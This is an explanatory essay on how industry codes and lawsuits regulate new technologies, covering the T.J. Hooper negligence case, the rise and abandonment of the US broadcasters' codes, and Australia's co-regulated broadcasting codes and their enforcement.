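# Industry codes and court cases as sources of rules for new technologies, from broadcasting to frontier AI

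## How industry codes and lawsuits make rules

New technologies usually reach the public before legislators have written statutes for them, and this period can last for decades. In the meantime, industry codes and court cases are two of the main sources of rules. Companies write the codes themselves, usually through a trade association, while lawsuits produce rules through judges' decisions or settlements. American radio and television, online platforms, the copying of music over the internet and, most recently, the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier AI) have all gone through such a period, although the mix of codes and lawsuits varied considerably.

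A norm is a rule of conduct that people expect the companies in an industry to follow, whether or not the law requires it. An industry code is a written set of norms that a group of companies or their trade association adopts. A norm is enforceable if someone outside a company can penalize the company for breaking it, and durable if companies still follow it after the political or legal pressure behind it has faded. A norm can have one of these properties without the other.

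### Who writes, who enforces, who judges

The three jobs in any kind of regulation are writing the rules, watching for breaches and acting on them, and deciding whether a particular act was a breach and what should follow. In direct regulation, public bodies do all three.

Self-regulation leaves all three to the industry, which has no legal duty to do any of them. In *Optimal conditions for effective self- and co-regulatory arrangements* (2015), ACMA, the Australian communications regulator, describes self-regulation as lacking a legal backstop, meaning a public authority or penalty that takes over when a company ignores the code. ACMA adds that pure self-regulation is rare, since governments are nearly always involved in some way.

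In co-regulation, the industry writes or runs the rules, and a public authority approves them and can enforce or replace them. *Directive (EU) 2018/1808* (2018), on audiovisual media, treats a legal link between the industry's scheme and the national legislator as the minimum, and allows the state to step in if the scheme misses its objectives. The link can be weak or strong. Among the forms that ACMA lists, a legislature can keep a reserve power to make a code compulsory, require the industry to have a code and impose one if none appears, or write the code into regulation, either for the companies that sign up or for the whole industry. Regulators do use such powers. ACMA refused to register a draft telecoms code that it thought weak on consumer protection, then moved to write its own enforceable standard, iTnews reported in *ACMA to set safeguards for telco consumers directly*.

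Litigation covers lawsuits by private parties, attorneys general or government departments, whether they end in a judgment or a settlement. It can produce a rule even when nobody set out to write one, as a by-product of deciding who should pay for something that went wrong.

| Path | Who writes the rule | Who enforces it | Who judges a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Companies or their trade association | The association | The association, or a panel it sets up |
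| Co-regulation | Industry, with a public authority's approval | Industry first, then the authority | Industry first, then the authority or a court |
| Litigation | A judge in a ruling, or the parties in a settlement | Whoever sues | A judge or jury |
| Direct regulation | Legislature or agency | Agency | Agency or court |

### From public alarm to a written code

An industry code usually begins when a product alarms the public or the press and legislators start to discuss a statute. This gives companies a new reason to act together, because a rule they write themselves will probably cost them less than one a legislature writes. Their trade association drafts the code, often after talks with officials, and the members sign it. The association then attaches a sanction, such as naming offenders in public, expelling them, or withdrawing a seal that members show to customers. American television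 stations that subscribed to their trade association's code, for instance, could display a Seal of Good Practice, which the association could take back.

Sanctions tend to be the weak point of industry codes. Expulsion hurts a company only as much as membership was worth to it, and a seal matters only if customers or advertisers look for it. Members therefore often comply for reasons outside the code. *The Use of Audited Self-Regulation as a Regulatory Technique* (1994), from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, gave four examples: the members' common incentives, monitoring by groups that a breach would harm, potential legal liability, and the potential for direct government regulation. The last two depend on courts and legislatures, so a code that rests mainly on them is likely to weaken when legislators lose interest or the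 lawsuits stop. European legislators reached a similar view from their experience with media codes, and the European Union's 2018 directive described a legislative backstop as an important success factor in getting companies to comply. The legislators gave no figures, so this should count as informed opinion from people who have some interest in the importance of legislation.

### From an injury to a rule

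A lawsuit starts from a harm that has already happened, or that someone says is about to. The party suing needs a legal ground. For a new technology this is often negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The standard of care is the level of precaution that the court requires of a reasonable company in the defendant's position. If no statute sets that level, the two sides have to argue about it.

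Much of the evidence in a lawsuit comes from the defendant. Under American procedure, each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question its employees under oath before trial, a stage called discovery. Through discovery, opponents obtain internal memos and test results that a company never meant to publish, and these sometimes reach the newspapers.

Then the court rules, or the parties settle. An appeal court's ruling can become a precedent, which the courts below it must follow in similar cases and other courts may follow if they find it persuasive. A settlement binds only those who sign it. If a judge enters the settlement as a court order, it becomes a consent decree, and the court can punish anyone who breaks it. A decision about one accident becomes an industry norm only when other companies, their lawyers and their insurers hear of the outcome and those companies change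 their practices to avoid being sued.

### The tugs without radios

The classic American case on how far an industry can set its own standard of care concerned the radio receiver, which was then quite new. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T. J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, left Hampton Roads in Virginia for New York and New England, each towing three barges of coal. They passed the harbour of refuge at Delaware Breakwater around midnight on 8 March and met a gale off Atlantic City the next day. The last barge in each tow sank. Four other tugs with similar tows had left the same waters on the same afternoon and taken shelter at the breakwater, and the masters of three of them testified that radio weather reports had influenced their decision. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* also had radios, but the sets were the masters' private property and neither worked properly; the one on the *Montrose* was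 home-made. No statute required a tug to carry a receiver.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), the trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found that the two tug masters had read the sky and the barometer competently, so the case against the tugs depended on their radios. One captain had testified that 90 per cent of coastwise tugs carried radios. The judge concluded that this custom was almost universal, and that the owner, which had fallen behind it, therefore had a duty to supply working sets.

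On appeal, the Second Circuit reached the same result in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) by nearly opposite reasoning. Judge Learned Hand found no general custom, since only one line supplied its tugs with radios and the rest left the matter to their crews. The owner could therefore argue that it had done no less than most of the trade. Hand held that this did not settle the question. Reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, he wrote, but a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and "Courts must in the end say what is required". A receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it gave the master of a slow, unwieldy tow warnings he could get in no other way.

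Fifteen years later, in another case about a barge, Hand expressed this kind of reasoning as a formula. A defendant who omits a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is the size of the loss. The formula does not include custom. The court did not need exact figures in the tug case, because *B* was the price of a radio and *L* was the loss of a barge carrying more than 1,700 tons of coal.

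Hand's 1932 opinion went further than the case required. Some masters had thought a radio necessary, and the court had only to hold that they were right and the others too slack. Hand added that some precautions are so imperative that even their universal disregard is no excuse, although the trade had not universally disregarded radio. That remark is a large part of what later courts took from the case. The Supreme Court of Washington applied it in full in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), holding eye doctors negligent for following their profession's practice of not routinely testing patients under forty for glaucoma. Other judges have been more cautious, and in 1996 the federal appeals court in Boston warned that a court needs good reason to find that a whole trade has lagged.

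Custom still matters a great deal, and New York's highest court explained why in *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), whose text appears in Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters*. In 1976 a tenant was severely cut when a shower door made of ordinary glass shattered. For years, landlords in the area had used safety glass or plastic whenever they installed such doors. The court held that this practice could be evidence against the landlord if it was well enough defined in the same business that he knew or should have known of it, even if it was not universal. It reasoned that custom is good evidence because it reflects many people's experience, shows that a precaution is practicable, and gives others a chance to learn the safe way of doing things. But the jury must still decide whether the custom is reasonable, and whether a defendant who followed it acted reasonably.

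An industry code can serve as evidence of custom, so following it gives a company some evidence that it took care, but not immunity. If a company ignores the code, its opponent can use that as evidence against it, and this applies to AI developers too. If legislators want compliance to protect a company fully, they have to create a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from a legal penalty if it follows a stated procedure or code.

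### Arguments over the two paths

Defenders of codes argue that the people who build a technology know best where it fails and can revise a code without waiting for a legislature. ACMA, following the OECD, lists greater flexibility, lower costs and quick handling of complaints among the possible benefits, and adds that self-regulation can suit fast-changing fields, where fixed rules soon go out of date. Critics reply that companies that know the dangers may profit from ignoring them, and may write a code that requires no more than they already do. A company that stays outside the code can also free-ride, benefiting from the calmer public mood while its rivals pay for the precautions. Stronger sanctions would help, but members who can punish outsiders can also use the code to keep new competitors out. Both ACMA and ACUS list barriers to entry among the risks.

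The severity of the possible harm also matters. The Australian Law Reform Commission, in *Factors in determining regulatory form*, considers self-regulation feasible for low-risk, low-impact problems that the market can fix. ACMA likewise suggests that serious risks to public health or safety may call for direct regulation. A technology that changes quickly and could do serious harm therefore meets one of ACMA's twelve conditions for a successful code and fails another, and ACMA leaves the weighing to judgement in each case. ACMA compiled the conditions from government and academic papers, not from a count of codes that worked and failed, so they are more useful as a checklist than for predicting whether a code will succeed.

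The American legal scholar Douglas Michael worked from actual programmes. He studied audited self-regulation, a form of co-regulation in which Congress or an agency delegates to a private body the power to apply and enforce the law, while the agency keeps the power to review what that body does and to act on its own. American stock exchanges and the certification of medical laboratories have both used it. In the form in which ACUS adopted them, the conditions for success are these:

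1. The members of the industry are organised, expert and motivated to comply.
2. The programme applies clear rules to individual cases, and the rules allow objective application.
3. The agency has enough expertise of its own to audit the private body.

Every programme in the survey that an agency ended or never put into effect lacked at least one of these conditions. ACUS also wanted legal safeguards, including a right of appeal to the agency and a power for the agency to change the private body's rules. The second condition is probably the hardest to meet for a new technology. An inspector can check whether a laboratory calibrated its instruments, but nobody can check objectively whether a novel product is safe until people have agreed on how to measure safety.

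Courts are more independent than industry codes. A judge does not need the industry's goodwill, can order a company to open its files, and can make it compensate the person it hurt, which few codes do. The usual objections are that courts are slow and that judges and jurors without training in a field have to settle technical questions in it. In the tug case, the barges sank in March 1928 and the appeal court ruled in July 1932. In the shower-door case, the tenant was still waiting six years after his injury, when the state's highest court ordered a new trial because the jury had heard about a statute that did not cover older doors. On technical questions, the court in the tug case had better evidence than most, since Hand remarked that courts seldom have the opinion of impartial experts who faced the same conditions and acted on their own advice. Such witnesses will be scarce where only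 the makers understand a technology. Courts also award damages only after someone has suffered a harm and can trace it to a defendant, which is a poor arrangement if the first harm might be very large.

### Questions for comparing cases

A trade association's code and a court's ruling are different kinds of rule, but the same five questions can be used to compare them: who wrote the rule, how specific it was, whom it bound, what consequences a breach had, and whether the rule outlasted the pressure that produced it. Specificity matters because a breach of a vague rule is hard to prove.

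In the tug case, a judge wrote the rule while deciding who should pay for two barges and their coal. The rule covered tugs with long, heavy tows, and Hand expressly left other vessels aside. It bound the owner in the case and, as precedent, the federal trial courts under the Second Circuit, though any owner who feared a similar suit had reason to obey it. For breaking the rule, the tugs' owner had to pay half the damages for the lost barges and share the liability for the cargo. The rule about receivers mattered only while some tugs lacked them, but a federal court in Wisconsin was still citing the principle about custom in 2023.

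## American broadcasters' codes and the lawsuits that ended them

The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), formed in 1923, is the trade association of American radio and television stations. From 1928 until the early 1980s, it issued codes on what stations should broadcast and how much advertising they should carry. The best known, the Television Code of 1952, lasted thirty years and covered most of what Americans watched. Writers and producers sued over one of its rules in 1975, the Department of Justice sued over three others in 1979, and the NAB then gave up the whole code.

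### Codes for radio

The NAB's first attempt at self-regulation concerned wavelengths. Until 1926 the Secretary of Commerce, Herbert Hoover, assigned each station a frequency and hours of operation under a 1912 statute. A court ruling that year and an opinion from the Attorney General on 8 July took that power away. Stations then moved to whatever wavelength they liked, about five new ones opened each week, and by December New York had 38 stations and Chicago 40. *Broadcast Self-Regulation* (MacCarthy, 1994) reports that the NAB sent all 536 stations a certificate promising to keep their old wavelengths and hours, and that only 150 signed it.

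MacCarthy, who worked for a Washington lobbying firm, attributes the failure to a lack of enforcement. The industry could have drawn up a workable plan, since Hoover had long relied on its advice at annual conferences. But any plan required some stations to close or stop broadcasting for part of the day, and no owner had much reason to do that while 386 others had made no such commitment. Congress ended the interference with the Radio Act of February 1927, which created a Federal Radio Commission to issue licences. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) replaced that commission in 1934.

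Licensing also gave the government a hold over programmes. More people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the new commission had to choose among applicants, and it announced early on that it would consider what each station broadcast. The NAB adopted its first programme code in January 1928, hoping to keep the commission out of programming. That code had no specific rules or sanctions. The second, adopted in March 1929, was more specific about advertising and banned commercials between 7 and 11 p.m. If someone accused a station in writing of breaching the code's ethical provisions, the NAB's board would investigate and tell the station its findings, but take no further action. There was no procedure for handling breaches of the advertising rules. Fewer than half of radio stations belonged to the NAB, members did not have to comply, and most stations ignored the code.

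In 1933 a version of the code became federal law. The National Industrial Recovery Act suspended the relevant antitrust rules and had each industry write a code of fair competition together with a new agency, the National Recovery Administration. President Roosevelt signed the broadcasters' code on 27 November. It dealt mostly with trade practices, such as undercutting published advertising rates, defaming competitors and taking money to plug songs. The NAB had played a large part in drafting the code, which bound every radio station, including non-members.

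This lasted eighteen months, until the Supreme Court decided *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935). A jury had convicted the Schechter brothers, who ran a slaughterhouse business in Brooklyn, of breaking the live poultry code, among other things by selling an unfit bird. The Court unanimously threw out the convictions. It held that the Constitution does not allow Congress to let the President approve codes of law written by trade groups with almost no standards to guide him. The ruling ended the codes of more than 500 industries at once, and the body supervising the broadcasting code closed the same month. *Schechter* is one reason why American co-regulation leaves the final decision to a public agency.

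The NAB went back to a voluntary code, which stations again ignored. In October 1938 Orson Welles's radio play of *The War of the Worlds* frightened some listeners, and two weeks later the FCC's chairman, Frank McNinch, warned broadcasters that if they did not police themselves, somebody else would. In 1939 the NAB adopted a code with a Code Committee to enforce it. Stations were to give controversial questions a fair share of time but not sell time for them, and were not to broadcast attacks on race or religion.

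The committee's first case concerned Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Michigan whose broadcasts had become openly antisemitic and who reached a national audience by buying time from individual stations. The committee prepared to cite him for violating the rule on selling time. Stations complied with the rule, Coughlin found it increasingly hard to get airtime, and by the end of September 1940 he was off the air. This is the clearest instance of an NAB code changing what Americans heard, although the code was not the only cause. WMCA in New York had already refused one of his broadcasts in 1938, and the war in Europe probably made other stations less willing to carry him.

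The FCC itself undid this rule in 1945, when it decided that stations should sell time for controversial views. The NAB rewrote the code to match and declared that the provisions were only a guide and that no committee would enforce them. The 1948 code was longer but had no effective enforcement either.

### The Television Code

In 1951 Senator William Benton proposed a Senate-appointed citizens' board to report each year on how well broadcasters served the public. The NAB had set up a television standards committee the month before, and it began drafting in July. The resulting Television Code took effect in March 1952. It urged stations to show more educational and cultural programmes, restricted violence and sex, and limited advertising. Any station could subscribe, whether or not it belonged to the NAB.

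A Review Board heard complaints. Subscribers could display the Seal of Good Practice, and the NAB could withdraw it for continuing, wilful or gross violations if two-thirds of its television directors agreed. In 1962 the NAB gave the daily work of monitoring radio and television to a Code Authority, and the Review Board began to hear appeals. The directors still made the final decision to suspend a subscriber, but this was self-regulation and carried no legal penalty.

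About 63 per cent of television stations subscribed to the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) television code in 1967. In 1978 the share was still only a little over 65 per cent, but those stations accounted for an estimated 85 per cent of all viewing, according to the trial judge's opinion in the later antitrust case, *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (Greene, 1982). The three national networks belonged to the NAB and supplied much of what their affiliates showed.

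Observers disagreed about how much a suspension would have hurt a station. The television journalist Les Brown (1995), in *Self-Regulation in American Television*, described the loss of the seal as the only penalty, and few viewers probably chose a channel by its seal. Greene thought the threat was real because he found that subscribers had a contractual duty to follow the code and that a suspended station stood to lose advertising. Both can be right, because the seal may have meant more to advertisers than to viewers.

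In 1963 the FCC proposed to make the code's advertising limits compulsory for every station. Broadcasters, who valued being able to opt out, went to Congress, the House passed a bill to stop the FCC, and the FCC dropped the plan. But it kept a version of the limits as a guideline for renewing licences. Its staff could renew a station's licence on their own if its advertising stayed within the guideline, while other applications had to go to the commissioners. Owners therefore had a reason to stay within the limits even if they didn't subscribe to the code. In 1974 the FCC decided not to write its own rule on advertising in children's programmes because the NAB had agreed to a limit of nine and a half minutes an hour.

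### What the code changed

The advertising limits were the most precise part of the code. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1982) reprints them from the code's last edition (July 1981). The table compares them with the limits Congress set in the Children's Television Act of 1990.

| Type of programme | Code limit, minutes per hour | 1990 statute |
|---|---|---|
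| Prime time, network affiliates | 9.5, plus 0.5 for promotions if needed | none |
| Prime time, independent stations | 14 | none |
| Most other times | 16 | none |
| Children's programmes, weekends | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Children's programmes, weekdays | 12 | 12 |

An inspector with a stopwatch could check rules like these, so they met ACUS's condition for audited self-regulation, that the rules can be applied objectively. Whether they reduced advertising is harder to establish. A limit reduces advertising only if stations would otherwise sell more time, and Greene could not tell from the documents before him whether they would have. Audience size, the FCC's guideline and viewers' patience also held advertising down. He later noted that nobody had shown that every subscriber used all the minutes the code allowed. The parties settled before the question could be resolved at trial.

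Advertising in children's programmes partly shows what happened after the NAB gave up its code. The FCC dropped its own advertising guidelines in 1984, so for some years neither the industry nor the regulator set a maximum. Action for Children's Television, a campaign group founded by parents, fought this in court and in Congress. President Reagan refused to sign a bill in 1988, but the Children's Television Act of 1990 became law without the signature of his successor, George H. W. Bush. Its weekend limit is a minute per hour looser than the NAB's was, but it applies to every commercial station and to cable operators, and the FCC can fine those who exceed it. In 2004 Viacom paid $1 million over advertising on its children's channel, Nickelodeon, far more than any station had paid for breaking the NAB's rule.

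The code had much less effect on programmes. From its first edition, it barred them from making violence attractive or letting it go unpunished. Senator Estes Kefauver nevertheless held hearings on television violence in 1954, and Senator Thomas Dodd held more from 1961 to 1964. In 1972 a scientific panel reporting to the Surgeon General tentatively concluded that watching violence caused aggressive behaviour. Phrases such as "excessively violent" left so much to judgement that a producer could nearly always argue that a scene complied. Cigarette commercials brought in about a tenth of broadcast advertising revenue, and the NAB also failed to restrict them before Congress banned them.

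Pressure on advertisers got the networks to cut back on violent programmes within two years, which the code had not done in twenty-five. In 1976 the National Parent-Teachers Association, the American Medical Association and a citizens' group began to publish which companies advertised during violent programmes, and threatened a boycott if nothing improved by the autumn of 1977. Companies moved their money, and the networks cancelled their weaker action series and added no new ones for the 1977–78 season. MacCarthy reports that the campaigners then declared victory and turned to other things, and that action series were back by the mid-1980s.

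### The family viewing policy in court

The code's best-known rule came directly from pressure by officials. In mid-1974 a committee of the House of Representatives told the FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, to report by the end of the year on what the agency was doing to protect children from violence and obscenity. Wiley believed a regulation would raise problems under the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, so he called in the networks' Washington representatives and suggested that programmes before 9 p.m. should be suitable for children. He also met the heads of the networks and warned in speeches that regulation or legislation might follow if the industry did nothing. CBS asked the NAB to change the code, and the NAB's code board did so in early 1975. The new rule kept entertainment unsuitable for a general family audience out of the first hour of network prime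 time and the hour before it.

The policy started that autumn. CBS moved *All in the Family*, a popular comedy about a bigoted father, to 9 p.m., though it insisted this was an ordinary scheduling decision. Network editors began reviewing scripts more strictly. In October 1975 the Writers Guild of America, along with directors, actors and several producers, sued the FCC, the three networks and the NAB. The producer of *All in the Family* brought a second suit for damages.

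The plaintiffs faced a difficulty, because the First Amendment restrains the government and not private companies. If the networks had chosen the policy freely, there was no case. The argument therefore ran as follows:

1. Every station needs a licence from the FCC, which in the 1970s came up for renewal every three years, and the networks owned stations themselves.
2. When the chairman of that agency suggests a policy and mentions regulation as the alternative, broadcasters cannot treat it as ordinary advice.
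3. The networks and the NAB adopted the policy because of this pressure, against their own preference.
4. The policy was therefore the government's act, and the government had restricted speech without even holding the public proceeding that a formal regulation requires.

After weeks of trial testimony, Ferguson (1976) accepted all of this in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC*. The judge found that the FCC had pressured the networks into a policy they did not want, and held that officials may make suggestions about programmes but may not back them with threats. He also faulted the broadcasters. In his view, a station violates the First Amendment if it carries out the government's wishes instead of using its own judgement, and so do stations that agree to hand their judgement to a trade association. He wrote that "censorship by government or privately created review boards cannot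 be tolerated."

The second half of that sentence was more dangerous for industry codes, because it would have applied even if officials had said nothing. Any code with an effective sanction makes individual stations follow a collective judgement, as it is meant to. The second half was also weaker, because it relied on the principle that each licensee must decide for itself what to broadcast, and a station that chooses to join a code, and can leave it, has arguably made such a decision. The judge's remedies were narrower than his language. He barred the NAB from enforcing the family viewing policy, left each network free to follow it independently, and refused to order *All in the Family* back to its old slot.

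The Ninth Circuit set the ruling aside in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1979) without deciding whether Wiley had coerced anyone. It held that the trial court should have let the FCC consider the matter first, partly because it was unclear whether the FCC could have imposed such a policy by regulation. If it could, the idea that only individual stations may decide what to broadcast was wrong.

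So the case went back to the FCC, whose former chairman, Wiley, was accused. Ferguson, the judge, had written in 1976 that elementary fairness required someone other than the FCC to decide the facts. In September 1983 the FCC found that Wiley had only "jawboned" the industry, urging it in public and private without coercion, and that the broadcasters had adopted the policy voluntarily. Ferguson had reached the opposite conclusion about the same meetings. His finding deserves more weight as history, because he had heard the witnesses and the FCC had an interest in the answer, but it no longer had any legal force. Both decisions relied on the distinction between persuasion and coercion, which is still law. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech.

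### The antitrust case

By the time the FCC cleared the family viewing policy, the code no longer existed. On 14 June 1979 the Department of Justice sued the NAB under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The department challenged three kinds of advertising rule but not the programme standards. According to its complaint, the networks alone had taken in more than $3.2 billion from advertisers in 1977.

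The time rules were the hourly limits in the table above. The interruption rules limited how often a station could break into a programme and how many announcements it could run in a row. Network prime time was limited to four breaks an hour, with at most four commercials in each. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982), these rules in effect set a minimum commercial length of thirty seconds. Sixteen thirty-second commercials fill eight minutes, and the breaks between programmes can supply the rest of the allowance. Sixteen ten-second commercials fill less than three minutes. The multiple-product rule barred companies from advertising two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than a minute.

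The government argued that when competing broadcasters agree to sell less advertising time, its price rises. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, without examining their effects. They judge the rest under the "rule of reason", asking whether the particular agreement suppresses competition more than it promotes it. The government wanted the court to treat all three sets of rules as illegal *per se*.

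On 3 March 1982 Judge Harold Greene held one of the National Association of Broadcasters' advertising rules illegal without a trial, but he refused to presume that its limits on commercial time and interruptions raised prices. He reasoned that the supply of advertising time might have been much the same without the code, because broadcast hours and frequencies were limited and stations had a duty to serve the public that kept them from filling their schedules with commercials. A trial would have to establish whether the rules reduced supply and, if so, whether this raised prices by more than a trivial amount.

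He thought the court could rule on the multiple-product rule without a trial. A company that wanted to mention two products in a thirty-second commercial had to buy sixty seconds instead, and on a popular network programme the extra time could cost well over $100,000. This was hardest on small firms, which could not use a few seconds of a successful product's commercial to introduce a second product, while larger competitors could afford the full minute. The NAB had adopted the rule in 1964 in place of an outright ban on such "piggyback" commercials. Advertisers protested, and some said it was illegal. The rule's stated purpose was to reduce clutter on the screen, and it may have done so, but it also made advertisers buy more airtime than they wanted from the broadcasters who had written it.

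The NAB appealed, then settled in July. The consent decree, which Greene approved on 23 November 1982, required it to cancel all three sets of rules and barred it for ten years from adopting, enforcing or suggesting any limit on the quantity, length or placement of television commercials. Each station could still set its own limits, and broadcasters could still lobby together for a law. The settlement also gave the NAB some protection against private lawsuits. Anyone injured by an antitrust violation can sue for three times the damage, and a final judgment for the government would have served as evidence in such suits. The NAB was to ask the appeal court to erase the March ruling, and the government promised not to object.

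Action for Children's Television asked the court to spare the limits on advertising to children. Greene (1982) sympathised but refused in *United States v. National Ass'n of Broadcasters*, his opinion approving the decree. He held that any exemption from antitrust law for a good social purpose had to come from Congress. He added that stations could act individually and that the FCC appeared to have the power to step in.

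Enforcement helped make the code effective, but it also made the code legally vulnerable. The NAB argued that its standards were voluntary guidelines, and a rule that nobody enforces is unlikely to raise prices. It lost that argument partly because of its monitoring, its hearings and its power to suspend subscribers. Greene held that members cannot defend a restraint on competition by calling it voluntary, but he did not hold that every enforceable code is illegal. Still, an association's lawyers could easily conclude that a code without sanctions was safer.

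### Why the NAB gave up the whole code

The decree named a handful of sections on advertising, so the NAB could have kept all its rules on violence, sex, children's programmes and the products that stations should not advertise. Instead, it chose to abandon the whole code shortly after the settlement. Brown writes that a federal court outlawed the code, which is a common overstatement.

Angela Campbell, a law professor at Georgetown University, offered the explanation in *Self-Regulation and the Media* (1999) that the threat of government regulation, which had kept the code alive, had gone. The dates fit this explanation well, since Mark Fowler, whom President Reagan chose to chair the FCC in 1981, wanted to remove as many rules as he could and compared television to a toaster with pictures. The earlier history fits too, because the NAB wrote or strengthened a code in 1928, 1939, 1951 and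 1975, each time officials seemed about to intervene. In 1990, when Senator Paul Simon was pushing a bill on television violence, the NAB issued new principles on violence, indecency, drugs and children's programmes.

The lawsuit and the deregulation arrived together, so the dates alone cannot show which ended the codes. MacCarthy names both as causes, along with broadcasters' growing belief that they had the same right to free speech as newspapers and that a code would endanger it. The 1990 principles help separate these causes, because by then the threat of regulation had returned and broadcasters still remembered the lawsuits. The principles repeated much of the old code's language on violence, but the NAB left each station to interpret and enforce them. The networks had told Simon that antitrust law kept them from setting joint standards. His bill, which became law at the end of 1990,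 removed that obstacle for three years for standards on violence, but the NAB still did not set up an enforcement body. In 1993 the Department of Justice advised that the companies could go on cooperating without the exemption, which suggests that they had overestimated the legal risk or found it a convenient excuse.

Campbell's explanation therefore accounts well for whether a code existed but less well for whether anyone enforced it. In 1946, for instance, the FCC was pressing stations hard on public service, yet the code the NAB produced two years later had no sanctions. The threat of regulation could get broadcasters to write rules, but they agreed to enforce them only when the threat was strong and the lawyers saw no great risk.

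Money may also have been a reason. If the government was right that the advertising rules raised prices, those rules earned broadcasters money, and the programme rules mostly lost them money. Once the advertising rules were gone, the NAB would have had less reason to keep a Code Authority for the rest. This is a guess, because nobody proved the effect on prices at trial, but it would help explain why the NAB gave up the whole code after losing only a few sections. The decree expired in November 1992, and the NAB did not bring the advertising limits back.

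### Two rules that courts made or upheld

Neither lawsuit against the code created much lasting precedent. The appeals court set aside Ferguson's ruling, and the settlement provided for Greene's to be erased. Two other cases, both from the 1960s, did set lasting precedents.

The first came from Jackson, Mississippi, where about 40 per cent of the population was Black and the television station WLBT promoted segregation and kept civil rights views off the air. In 1964 the Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ, which had monitored the station's programmes to collect evidence, asked the FCC not to renew its licence. Until then only people with an economic stake, or whose signal a station disturbed, could object to a renewal, and the FCC took the view that ordinary viewers had no right to take part. In *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966) the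 federal appeal court in Washington held that responsible representatives of the audience could take part too. The FCC held a hearing and renewed the licence anyway. In 1969 the same court overturned the renewal, and the owner, Lamar Life Insurance, lost the station.

In the 1970s, citizens' groups often used their new right to challenge licence renewals. It became less useful in the Fowler years, when Congress lengthened television licences from three years to five and the FCC reduced the renewal form to little more than a postcard. Brown records that most of the groups disappeared in those years. The right remained, and in 2023 the Media and Democracy Project used it to challenge the renewal of a Fox station in Philadelphia over the network's coverage of the 2020 election. The FCC dismissed the petition in January 2025, as it has nearly all such petitions.

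The other case concerned the fairness doctrine, a policy the FCC stated in 1949 that required stations to cover controversial public issues and give opposing views a reasonable chance to be heard. A related rule gave people the right to reply to personal attacks on them in a broadcast. In 1964 a radio station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused him free time to answer. In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969) the Supreme Court upheld both the doctrine and the right of reply. It reasoned that the government may require licence holders to share their frequencies because there are too few for everyone who wants one, and that the rights of listeners come before those of the broadcaster. Greene relied on the same scarcity in 1982 when he declined to condemn the NAB's time limits without a trial.

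In *Red Lion* (1969), the Supreme Court allowed the FCC to have a fairness doctrine but did not require one. The FCC dropped it in 1987, after an appeal court ruled that the agency was free to do so, and Reagan vetoed a bill that year to write the doctrine into law. The right of reply to personal attacks lasted until 2000, when the appeal court in Washington ordered the FCC to repeal it. The precedent on scarcity has outlasted these rules. The Supreme Court declined to extend it to cable television in 1994 and to the internet in 1997, and Justice Clarence Thomas questioned it in 2009, but the Court did not overrule it in any of those cases.

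## Australia's registered industry codes, from broadcasting to AI chatbots

Nobody could enforce the NAB's code once the NAB gave it up. Australian broadcasting codes are co-regulated, which means a public regulator backs them. Parliament set up this system for radio and television in the Broadcasting Services Act 1992 and reused it in the Online Safety Act 2021. The 2021 Act covers social media, messaging, search engines and websites, and AI chatbots are covered through those categories. The online system has much larger penalties, but in November 2026 Parliament voted for a law that replaces it.

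### How a broadcasting code becomes binding

Each branch of Australian broadcasting has a trade association, such as Free TV Australia for commercial television stations, that drafts its code. The associations also monitor and administer the codes, according to ACMA's *alcohol advertising under the Free TV Code*. ACMA registers a draft if it provides appropriate community safeguards, if most providers in that branch have endorsed it, and if the public has had an adequate chance to comment. A code is not enforceable until it is registered, ACMA notes. The last two tests are fairly easy to check, but the first is a judgement about content, and the commercial television stations' revised code failed it in 2025.

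A listener who objects to a programme has to complain to the station first. ACMA steps in only if the station does not reply or the listener finds the reply unsatisfactory. It then compares the broadcast with the code and decides whether to investigate.

If a code does not protect the public well enough, ACMA can write a programme standard, which binds stations directly. A court can fine a station for breaking a standard, but not for breaking a code. For example, radio station 2UE paid a civil penalty of A$360,000 because its presenter John Laws had not disclosed commercial agreements as a standard required, according to a University of Technology Sydney media-policy newsletter (UTS, 2026). For a code breach, ACMA has three main options: it can settle the matter informally, accept a court-enforceable undertaking (a written promise), or add a condition to the station's licence. The condition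 can simply require the station to obey the code. The station can ask a tribunal to review the condition (ACMA, 2026).

### The Kyle & Jackie O Show

*The Kyle & Jackie O Show*, a radio programme that the KIIS network broadcast in Sydney and Melbourne, went through most of these steps. The commercial radio code requires programmes to respect "generally accepted standards of decency". After the show breached this rule in 2021, ACMA accepted an undertaking from the Sydney station in 2023. The station promised to train its staff and report to ACMA, and it hired a second censor. It did not promise to obey the decency rule, so the station did not breach its undertaking when the show broke the rule again.

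ACMA found nine breaches of the decency rule in broadcasts from August to December 2024, and reported the first results in *Kyle & Jackie O Show breaches decency rules* (2025). In one game, the hosts played recordings of staff members urinating and guessed who was who. In March 2026 ACMA added conditions to both stations' licences for five years. According to ACMA's *New broadcasting rules for Kyle & Jackie O Show licensees* (2026), the stations must keep highly offensive and sexually explicit material out of any programme with either presenter, and must pay for an independent audit of how they are run. By then, the network's owner, ARN, had ended Kyle Sandilands's contract and the show had left KIIS.

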